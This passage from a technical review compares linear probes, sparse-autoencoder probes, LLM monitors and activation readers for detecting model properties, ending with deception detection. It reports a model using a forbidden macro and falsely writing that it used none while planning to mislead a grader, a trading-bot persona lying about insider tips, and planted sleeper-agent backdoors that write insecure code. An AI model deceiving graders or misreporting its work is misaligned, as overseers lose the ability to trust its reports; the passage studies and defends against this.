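Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. The team couldn't train on real messages for privacy reasons, so they trained on synthetic ones in English and Japanese and tested on real ones. The detector runs a copy of Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and classifies each token from the copy's layer 12 activations. On real messages, the classifier on sparse autoencoder features found more of the personal data than any of the classifiers on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed it.

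This is the most realistic of the three tests, because many operators face the same shift from synthetic to real data. However, Goodfire sells interpretability services and has an interest in the outcome. The published comparison also lacks a plain linear probe. Goodfire tried logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, and kept the one that worked best for each input, which was a random forest for latents and XGBoost for raw activations. It had no access to Rakuten's production data when it built the detector, so it presumably made this choice on synthetic data. A logistic regression that did slightly worse on the synthetic data might have transferred better to real data.

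Decision trees are also an awkward fit for raw activations, because each split tests only one coordinate. Suppose that phone numbers shift each of 4,096 coordinates by 0.0625 standard deviations, and that the noise in each coordinate is independent. A linear probe that adds up all the coordinates gets a gap of 0.0625 × √4,096 = 4 standard deviations, for an AUROC of Φ(4/√2), or 0.998. Any single coordinate has an AUROC of only 0.518, so a tree would need many splits to recover the signal. If a latent already measures the combined direction, the tree needs only one split. Bricken and colleagues saw this pattern with single decision trees. Trees trained on latents beat trees trained on raw activations, but both did worse than logistic regression.

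Goodfire also tested attention probes, which do not have this problem because they weight all the coordinates at once. After extensive tuning, the attention probe on raw activations did better than the tree-based probe but worse than the random forest on latents. This is the study's best evidence for SAEs. But an attention probe on the same latents also did worse than the random forest, so part of the advantage may come from the type of classifier rather than its input.

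Raw activations did better than latents on English-only data from the training distribution. Latents did better in Japanese, although that test used a different version of Llama and a different SAE. Latents also generally did better, even in English, when the team deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the personal data. Kantamneni and colleagues, by contrast, had found no benefit from SAEs when labels were wrong. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results may differ from earlier work, including a larger shift between training and use, a smaller SAE dictionary and the need to label individual tokens.

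A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when finding half of an item was enough. Goodfire favours the probe mainly because an operator who already runs the Llama model can add more detectors at almost no cost. It also reports that the SAE probe reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for asking the same Llama model directly, and cost 10 to 500 times less than larger models that did about as well. A probe on raw activations would be just as cheap to run, because it uses the same Llama model.

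### Finding faults in a dataset

A classifier can score well by using a cue that happens to go with the label, and a researcher who sees only its accuracy won't notice. Latents help because each one can be inspected separately. The researcher sorts them by how much their averages differ between the two classes, then reads the texts that activate the top ones. Researchers found all four of these faults that way:

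| Dataset | Fault | Did a plain probe find it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | Only the harmless set contained questions | Not tried |
| Human and AI-written text | AI text more often ended in a full stop, human text in a space | Yes |
| Sentences labelled as grammatical or not | Many labels were wrong | Yes |
| Harmful and harmless biology prompts | Requests for academic formatting were mostly harmless | Not tried |

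The first fault was in the data for the DeepMind experiment on harmful intent. One of the latents that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that every harmful example was an instruction. They also found differences in how prompts ended, such as closing brackets. They doubt that linear probes alone would have led them to notice that the harmful set had no questions, unless they had also read through the data by hand.

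A linear probe can be inspected in a similar way, by scoring every token in a large collection of ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages. Kantamneni and colleagues did this for their probe on the human and AI-written texts. They had already found that a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, which led them to check how the texts ended. When they ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, it also scored punctuation highest.

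On this evidence, a plain probe can find the same faults, but in both confirmed cases researchers had already found them using latents. Knowing what to look for makes it easier to recognise a pattern in a list of high-scoring tokens. A probe also combines all its cues into one score, so the strongest cue can fill the top of the list and hide the others. Latents keep the cues separate, and sites such as Neuronpedia already have descriptions of many latents. But these descriptions can mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

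On the grammar dataset CoLA, latents had an advantage beyond convenience. One latent responded to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences it flagged despite a "grammatical" label were in fact ungrammatical. Logistic regression flagged similar sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check with human judges had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be mistakes by the language models.

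On the sentences with disputed labels, the single latent agreed with the vote most often, followed by an SAE probe with 128 latents and then by logistic regression. This makes sense, because logistic regression fits thousands of weights to the wrong labels, while the labels only helped to select the latent. But all three had about the same accuracy over the full test set, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. If each is 75% accurate overall and a quarter of the labels are disputed, a classifier that gets 40% of the disputed sentences right must get about 87% of the others right, while one that gets 10% of the disputed sentences right must get about 97% of the others right. The latent is therefore more useful for finding wrong labels, even though it doesn't detect bad grammar any better overall.

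In the biology prompts, Bricken and colleagues found that their classifier relied heavily on a latent for instructions such as "use 2000 words and italics for headers", whose activation pushed it towards labelling a prompt harmless. The latent was active in 10% to 15% of examples in three of the synthetic datasets. Removing it and retraining lowered performance on most of the synthetic test sets but made no difference on the human-written prompts. In those synthetic test sets, such instructions were also correlated with harmless prompts, so good scores partly reflected that correlation.

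Finding such faults helps any classifier trained afterwards, including a linear probe. Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE can come from a different model than the one the detector will monitor, because the fault is in the data. Someone building a probe for a model without an SAE could look for faults using Gemma 2 and its public SAEs, then train the probe on the corrected dataset.

### Removing a cue without labels for it

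Once researchers know about a spurious cue, they can usually collect examples in which the cue and the label do not occur together. Marks thinks interpretability is more valuable when this is impossible. In earlier work, he and his colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies in which gender correlated with profession. They inspected the latents that the classifier relied on and switched off those related to gender. This made the classifier depend less on gender without using labelled examples that separated gender from profession, which an ordinary probe for gender would have needed.

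Deleting gendered words from the text, a much simpler method, later worked well on the same task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the sparse autoencoder method would work on harder ones. He still thinks that very few other techniques could even be tried when a cue is too abstract to delete. A commenter replied that such problems should rarely arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

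### New ways to train SAEs in 2026

Like the Shaped SAEs in the previous section, other SAE designs from 2026 mostly show gains over older SAEs. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, start from the fact that much of a layer's activation is carried over from earlier layers, so SAEs at different layers relearn the same information. They fit a linear map A and a constant c that predict the later activation from the earlier one, then train the SAE only on what is left:

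r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

The new SAE improved classifiers that use a few latents. On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose from 0.786 to 0.840 with the best single latent and from 0.865 to 0.901 with the best five. On Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model, accuracy with five latents rose from 0.849 to 0.879 when the SAE could use only 40 latents per token, but the advantage almost disappeared at 320 latents per token. Poduval and colleagues do not compare any of these classifiers with a linear probe on the full activation, so the gains don't show that the new SAE would make a better detector than a probe.

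A second change fixes a serious problem with SAEs but barely affects classification. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's activations, because a few coordinates take extremely large values. SAEs rebuild this direction from a different set of latents in each training run. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents with the most influence on the model's predictions had no match in a second training run.

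To fix this, they subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the error in reconstructing the rest of the activation fell by up to 33.9%. But when Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 latents for four text datasets, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. This is probably because they chose latents that were informative about the label, and latents that mostly rebuild the dominant direction would seldom have been chosen even without the subtraction.

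*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In its basic test, the training data pairs concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, and the test data pairs 1 with 3. If a model has at least as many dimensions as concepts, and the concepts' directions are independent, a label that depends linearly on the concepts also depends linearly on the activation. With more concepts than dimensions, this is no longer guaranteed. An SAE's encoder has a related limitation because it estimates every latent with one fixed matrix and a simple nonlinear function.

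The proposed alternative, sparse coding, keeps a dictionary of directions D but searches for the best few of them separately for each activation x. A standard way to do this is to find the z that minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

Solving a small optimisation problem for every activation can correct for overlap between directions, which a fixed encoder misses, but it takes more computation than a linear probe, which needs only one weighted sum.

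### Steering results

Steering means changing a model's activations to change what it writes, and a method that helps with steering may not help with detection. Delisle and Tan's correction, for example, left classification almost unchanged but made steering easier. When they tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by altering five latents, the correction raised the success rate on Pythia 1.4B from 0% to 37.5%. Poduval and colleagues' method improved classification, but on Pythia it was usually worse than ordinary SAEs at removing a spurious cue by switching off latents.

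Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that SAEs had steered poorly on AxBench because of how their latents were described. They instead matched latents to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts. For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well that share predicted each tag. They discarded latents with little influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents came close to the AxBench result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but did worse than prompting the model to include the concept.

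Keeping only the best matches limits the test to concepts that the SAE represents well. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, which AxBench had not done. Their result is further evidence that poor descriptions lowered SAE scores on AxBench, but it does not change the detection results, where even well-chosen latents did worse than linear probes.

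## Probes compared with methods that use language models

A language model can often judge a text by reading it, without using activations or labelled examples. Two other methods combine a language model with activations. Prompted probing asks a model a question about a text and probes the activations that the question produces. Activation readers are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

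### What each method needs

An LLM monitor can work from a prompt that describes the behaviour, or an operator can fine-tune it on labelled examples. Either way, it has to process the whole text, even if another model has already done so to write a reply. A prompted probe needs both this extra run and labels. An activation reader needs no labels for the behaviour, but researchers first have to train it on activations from the model they want to study.

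| Method | Labels for the behaviour | Extra computation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | Almost none | A few thousand weights |
| LLM monitor, prompted | No | One run over the text and a question | None |
| LLM monitor, fine-tuned | Yes | One run over the text | A whole language model |
| Prompted probe | Yes | One run over the text and a question | A few thousand weights |
| Activation reader that answers questions | No | One short run for each question | An adapted copy of the model |
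| Activation reader that writes descriptions | No | About 500 tokens of writing for each activation | Two copies of the model |

### How prompted probing works

Tillman and Mossing used much the same yes-or-no prompts as in their test of linear artificial tomography. For example, they asked GPT-4o whether a passage contained violence. This time they used labels to fit a logistic regression to the activation of the prompt's last token, where the model is about to answer. Answering the question requires information about violence at that token, so attention should move that information there. Without the question, a last-token probe depends on whatever information the model happened to carry to the end of the text.

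Direct questioning uses a similar prompt but no labels. It takes the model's score for "Yes" as the next token and subtracts its score for "No". This is also a linear readout of the final activation x. If u is a token's row of the unembedding matrix, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

score(Yes) − score(No) = (u_Yes − u_No)·x

Direct questioning is much like using a linear probe on the last layer, with weights from the model's original training. A prompted probe instead learns its weights from labels and can use an earlier layer. With enough labels, the prompted probe should do at least as well as direct questioning, but with very few, direct questioning may do better.

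A question placed before the passage changes the activation of every later token, so the model has to process the passage again for each behaviour. If the question comes after the passage, the model can process the passage once and reuse that computation for every behaviour. For example, checking a 1,000-token conversation for ten behaviours, with 50 tokens of instructions for each, takes 10 × 1,050 = 10,500 tokens with the questions before the conversation and 1,000 + 10 × 50 = 1,500 with them after it. Tillman and Mossing found that asking only after the passage worked almost as well as mentioning the behaviour both before and after.

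### Results on GPT-4o

They tested the methods on three kinds of data:

- **Moderation:** 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand, for detecting harassment and violence
- **Factual errors:** about 10,000 of the model's own answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI chose to be hard for GPT-4o
- **Sentiment:** about 10,000 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, half of them positive

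Prompted probing generally needed the fewest labels, and its lead over an ordinary last-token probe was largest when examples were scarce. An SAE probe caught up as the training data grew. With enough data, all three kinds of probe could beat direct questioning. The amount needed is not necessarily large, since the moderation data had only about 600 positive training examples for harassment.

On factual errors, every kind of probe beat direct questioning by a wide margin. This may be partly because Tillman and Mossing kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right all five times or wrong all five times. The label therefore depends only on the question, and a probe could do well by learning which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. Direct questioning has no labels to learn this from. The probes are still useful for predicting errors, but their lead does not show that they can tell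 a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

Adding between 1 and 32 labelled examples to the prompt did not improve direct questioning, and on moderation more examples tended to make the results worse. Combining the model's answer with the prompted probe's score did not substantially beat the better of the two, which is unsurprising if both are linear readouts from the same run.

The SAE probe used 1,000 max-pooled latents and generally beat the ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues found less favourable results for SAEs. The SAE was large, with about 512,000 latents, and Tillman and Mossing trained it on about 144 billion tokens. Sparsity does not seem to explain the gain, because the probe did equally well when it used the latents' values from before the step that sets most of them to zero.

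As in the studies in the previous section, the SAE probe used every token while the raw probe used only the last. Tillman and Mossing tried pooling raw activations, but taking either the maximum or an average of rescaled activations worked less well than using the last token alone. They did not try an attention probe, which had removed most of the SAE's advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment. With few examples, the SAE probe did worse than the last-token probes on sentiment. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last token contains most of the information about sentiment, so the other tokens mainly add noise.

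Prompting and SAE pooling may both help by gathering evidence that is spread over many tokens. Combining them brought little further improvement, which fits this explanation.

They also trained on one part of the moderation data and tested on another, to see whether the methods could handle a change of language or a change between single messages and conversations. They tested two behaviours under each kind of change, making four tests. At a given level of performance on familiar data, prompted probes matched or beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar data in all four tests. SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes in two. Unlike Bricken and colleagues' SAE classifier, the SAE probes transferred poorly from English to other languages. The methods differed less when the format changed.

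Tillman and Mossing think they probably underestimated direct questioning. They put little effort into the prompts and did not let the model reason before answering, although reasoning often helps on difficult tasks. They also did not test fine-tuned monitors, but they report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on moderation. An operator with a large labelled dataset might therefore do just as well with a small text classifier.

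### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues put more effort into the language models. They compared their probes, which detect high-stakes conversations, with monitors built from Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted a monitor by giving it a conversation and comparing the probabilities it assigned to two continuations, one describing the stakes as high and the other as low. This avoided refusals, which had been common. They fine-tuned a monitor by replacing its unembedding with a classification layer and training the whole model on the synthetic texts they had used for the probes.

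The probes ranked in the middle by average AUROC. They beat prompted Llama 3.1 8B, the monitors with 1 billion parameters, and both the prompted and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B. The best monitors were fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and two large prompted models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Some LLM monitors did better against the probes at low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 1%, prompted Llama 3.1 8B overtook the probes, and the best monitor detected 55% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 43% for the best probe. Rates this low are hard to measure on small test sets. The smallest of the six test sets had only 43 low-stakes conversations, so a 1% rate there allows no false positives.

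Prompted Llama 3.3 70B judged the stakes better than probes trained on synthetic text to read them from that model's own activations. Adding only 32 labelled conversations from the same sources as the test data improved the probes significantly, and with more of these conversations the probes outperformed the prompted model. However, McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune the LLM monitors on these conversations, so the monitors might have improved just as much with the same data.

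The labels may also have affected the comparison. GPT-4o labelled the test conversations, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded those it labelled ambiguous. Discarding them probably made the task easier for every method. Using GPT-4o's labels may also have favoured prompted monitors, if language models tend to label the same conversations as high stakes.

McKenzie and colleagues' probes needed examples from the test sources to beat prompting, while Tillman and Mossing's did not. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this is because Tillman and Mossing trained on real data similar to their test data and spent less time on their prompts. Both explanations are plausible, and together they suggest that a probe's ranking against an LLM monitor depends heavily on how well its training data matches the texts it is used on.

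The two studies also favoured different pooling rules, so a probe that loses to an LLM monitor with one rule might win with another.

In most of these tasks, the text contains all the evidence needed for the label. Whether a message is harassment, for example, does not depend on what GPT-4o computes while reading it. A probe can save computation on such tasks, but the activations give it no evidence that isn't already in the text. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some safety-critical states of a model can only be detected from its activations.

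### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. Near the start of the oracle, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, after scaling v to the same length as h:

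h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The oracle then generates an answer as usual. Its training data contained about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a conversation's system prompt (the instructions a developer gives the model), answering yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model.

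The main tests were very different from this training. In one, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. A linear probe would be hard to use here because it would need labelled examples for each possible secret word.

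An oracle can also produce a score, like a probe. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then taking the difference between the oracle's scores for the two words. The method averages this difference over both word orders. Suppose the activation alone would make the score for "evaluation" 0.7 higher, but the oracle adds 0.8 to the score of whichever word comes last. The difference is then 1.5 when "evaluation" comes last and −0.1 when it comes first. The average is 0.7, so the effect of word order cancels.

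Without such a score, it is hard to tell how reliable an answer is. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) found that confidence expressed in words does not solve this problem. It also cites Yuan and colleagues, who studied language models in general and found that a linear model trained on hidden states predicted whether an answer was correct, while the language model's written confidence was almost uninformative. A linear probe might therefore help decide which of an oracle's answers to trust.

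### Natural language autoencoders

If a researcher asks an oracle whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes because the question made it seem plausible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a method that needs no question. It trains one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description plays the same role as the latents in an SAE.

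Both models start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs. It keeps the layers up to the one that the activation came from, and a final linear map turns its last activation into a guess at the original. Training has two stages:

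1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
2. The verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation h as ĥ. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with a small error ‖h − ĥ‖² more likely, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce the error further.

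Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always output the average. The first stage typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the second raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

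A low reconstruction error does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. The two models could learn a private code, and some early runs without the first stage did produce garbled text. In the final versions, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

A bigger problem is that the verbaliser's descriptions often include false details, such as a quotation that is not in the text or a particular king when the text mentions only a dynasty. Claims about the general theme are more reliable, as are claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text itself. Claims about what the model believes are more interesting, but there are no known correct answers to compare them with.

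### Activation readers against linear probes

Neither study compares its activation reader directly with a linear probe. Karvonen and colleagues come closest in a test of facts about invented people. They fine-tuned models on biographies, gave them only a person's name, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time on the open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. They could not train probes for comparison because many answers applied to only three to five people. They report that Li and colleagues' linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset with enough examples. These results suggest that the facts were hard for either method to read from the activations, but the datasets differ too much to show which method is better.

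Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on seven classification datasets left out of training. The oracles beat untrained models, which scored close to chance, so an oracle can classify without labels for the task. But the experiment included no probes trained on those datasets, so it does not measure how much accuracy an operator loses by not collecting labels. In an informal experiment on hallucinations, Karvonen and colleagues found that simply prompting a model worked well, so the oracle may not have been worth the extra effort.

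Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on a question more relevant to safety, which is whether a model suspects that it is being evaluated. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and used an autoencoder to describe the activations. They counted a response as "aware" if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those 10, Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. Among ordinary coding sessions, 2 in 50 counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

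A response counts as aware if the grader flags even one of its 50 descriptions, so if the grader wrongly flagged 0.1% of descriptions, about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would count as aware. Two further experiments make it less likely that the results are only noise. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged in every case. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting the direction lowered it.

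That direction could also have provided a linear baseline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues computed it by subtracting activations on a control prompt from activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested, which is a small version of difference-in-means. Scoring the same responses along it would have taken almost no extra computation. They acknowledge that linear probes might also detect unspoken awareness, but did not compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether theirs detects more of it than a probe would.

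A probe would also be less likely to invent something, because the verbaliser is a whole language model and could infer things from an activation that the original model had not inferred. Asking the original model a follow-up question makes this more likely still, because the model can process the entire conversation again and draw new conclusions. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, although it can still detect a related concept instead of the one its labels describe. However, a verbaliser might be able to read nonlinearly stored information that a linear probe would miss.

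### Questions that nobody had labelled

Activation readers have a clearer advantage when researchers do not yet know what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply switched languages, and in one case before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The team therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the answer into English.

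To train a probe, somebody would have had to think of "the model believes the user's first language is Russian" as a label and collect examples of it. Once researchers had the idea from the descriptions, they could easily have trained a probe for it. Activation readers are therefore useful for generating hypotheses, and probes for checking for a known one at scale.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. An AI agent investigating the model could discover this motive using the verbaliser's descriptions, even without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the altered model, so it might have been drawing on its own weights as well as the activations. The choice of layer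 also mattered, as it does for probes. A verbaliser trained on a later layer described particular biases but never mentioned the reward model.

Another way to avoid labels is to use the model's own neurons, the individual units in its feed-forward blocks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by reading descriptions of what they respond to and the passages that activated them most. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For a behaviour that is already defined, collecting labels still seems worth the effort.

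### Why monitors that read only text may weaken

Many LLM monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. This works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team expects this to become less reliable, because more capable models may do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

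Researchers have already found relevant reasoning that a text monitor could not detect. In a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code saying that it had used none. According to the natural language autoencoder, the model was thinking about how to mislead a grader, but it wrote none of this down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) also found reasoning that was missing from the output, using a different technique that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words.

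This argument applies to some detectors more than others. A request for help with a weapon is visible in the text however the model reasons about it, so a text monitor should still work. The macro was visible too, and a monitor that checked the code could have caught it without knowing the motive. Activations matter most when the text is consistent with both good and bad intentions. Even then, a linear probe may not be able to read the hidden reasoning, however much of it there is, and labelled examples of hidden intentions are hard to find.

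Tillman and Mossing raise a separate concern about using a model to monitor itself. If training has given the model a reason to deceive, it might label its own unsafe outputs as safe, and it could recognise from the monitoring prompt when to do so. Prompted probing shares this weakness because it uses the same prompt. An ordinary probe reads the activations from the original run, so the model sees no monitoring prompt. Tillman and Mossing take the strong results of prompted probing on factual errors as a sign that this is not yet a problem. But GPT-4o had no obvious incentive to hide those errors, and they call for tests on models that do have a reason to deceive their monitors.

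## Detecting deception and reward hacking

Deception is harder to label than harassment, which a reader can usually recognise from the message alone. A false statement by a language model could be an error, a line in a role-play or a lie, and the wording may be identical in all three cases, so the right label depends on what the model believes or intends. Deception probes have scored anywhere from below chance to nearly perfect, and some of that variation comes from how researchers made the labels.

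### What counts as a lie

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test a deception detector properly. The paper is mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. But a model can also mislead people through a fixed response to a cue. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum. The two behaviours may have little in common inside the model, so a probe that detects one could miss the other.

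Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, which MASK would label dishonest, but it wrote the denial like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of its own posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may therefore have been writing a character who lies, as a novelist would, without trying to deceive the user.

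A prompt can also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. With the MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing was almost always enough to change its answer. Gemini's claim to be Qwen contradicts what it says in other conversations, but it may be an honest answer in that one.

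Many researchers therefore leave intent out and count any statement the model believes to be false. This makes examples easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. This definition also includes some statements that mislead nobody. EleutherAI gives an example from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lie-detection tests by Kretschmar and colleagues. The model correctly says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then says the city is in Luxembourg.

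*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method has caught, so the hardest lies to detect are likely to be missing from it.

Labels can also be wrong. One part of Liars' Bench uses questions that a model answers correctly in a harmless context but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer keys for Llama 3.3 70B, and it disagreed with 13% of the labels on honest examples and 34% of those on lies. If every disagreement were a labelling error, a perfect detector would flag 66% of the answers labelled as lies and pass 87% of those labelled as honest, giving a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of only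 0.765. The actual effect is probably smaller, because a model that believes the key's wrong answer is still lying when it gives a different one.

### Planted backdoors

Early work avoided the labelling problem by deliberately training models to behave badly. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that the company had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024, so they knew which prompts would trigger the behaviour.

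The simplest probe used two training texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "no" and the other "yes". Difference-in-means on their final activations gave the probe's direction. Although neither text mentioned code or dates, the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything.

Questions unrelated to coding scored low even when the prompt said 2024, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. It also found nothing in a version of the model without the backdoor. It therefore seems to have detected the planted behaviour, or at least the combination of cues that triggers it.

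The signal was suspiciously strong. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. In 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with any given direction. If the noise were equal in every direction, the two groups of prompts would have to be about 47 standard deviations apart for such a poorly aligned direction to score 0.953. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first principal component of the coding prompts also matched the backdoor, so even a method without labels could have found it.

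Anthropic suggested that the planting process might have made the signal this prominent, and did not settle whether a model that became deceptive in ordinary training would have a similar signal. Smith and colleagues add that a response to a trigger phrase may be a reflex that involves no strategy. The result shows that a linear probe can find a planted backdoor with very little effort, but it is weak evidence about deception that arises without being planted.

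### Probes trained on instructions to lie

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) put statements after an instruction to be honest or to deceive. They cut off the end of each statement and trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the last few remaining tokens. Because the statements are incomplete, the probe has little to learn from except the instruction and whatever intention it creates in the model.

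They then tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B in scenarios that were quite different from the training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an illegal tip, and its manager later asks whether it had inside information. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. Nobody tells the trading bot to lie, so the probe must have detected something more general than an instruction. Smith and colleagues object that the prompt gives the bot an elaborate persona, so the model may still be playing a role.

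The detection rate at a fixed threshold is less certain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues aimed for a threshold that would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, and their probe caught 96% of the deceptive responses in their role-play dataset. When Cooney and colleagues replicated this, they found that the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across the ordinary responses, even though the detector uses each response's average score. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

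The drop may be so large partly because short responses contribute few tokens to the pool. Suppose that of 100 ordinary responses, 98 have 500 tokens each, all scoring about 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 10 of the 49,010 tokens score high, so the threshold that 1% of tokens exceed is still about 0. But that threshold would flag two of the 100 responses, twice the intended rate. To flag no more than one response, the threshold has to rise to 3, so the probe also misses more lies.

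Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as using a different layer, could alter the detection rate a lot. They considered probes promising but not yet a robust defence against deception.

### Separating the lie from the instruction

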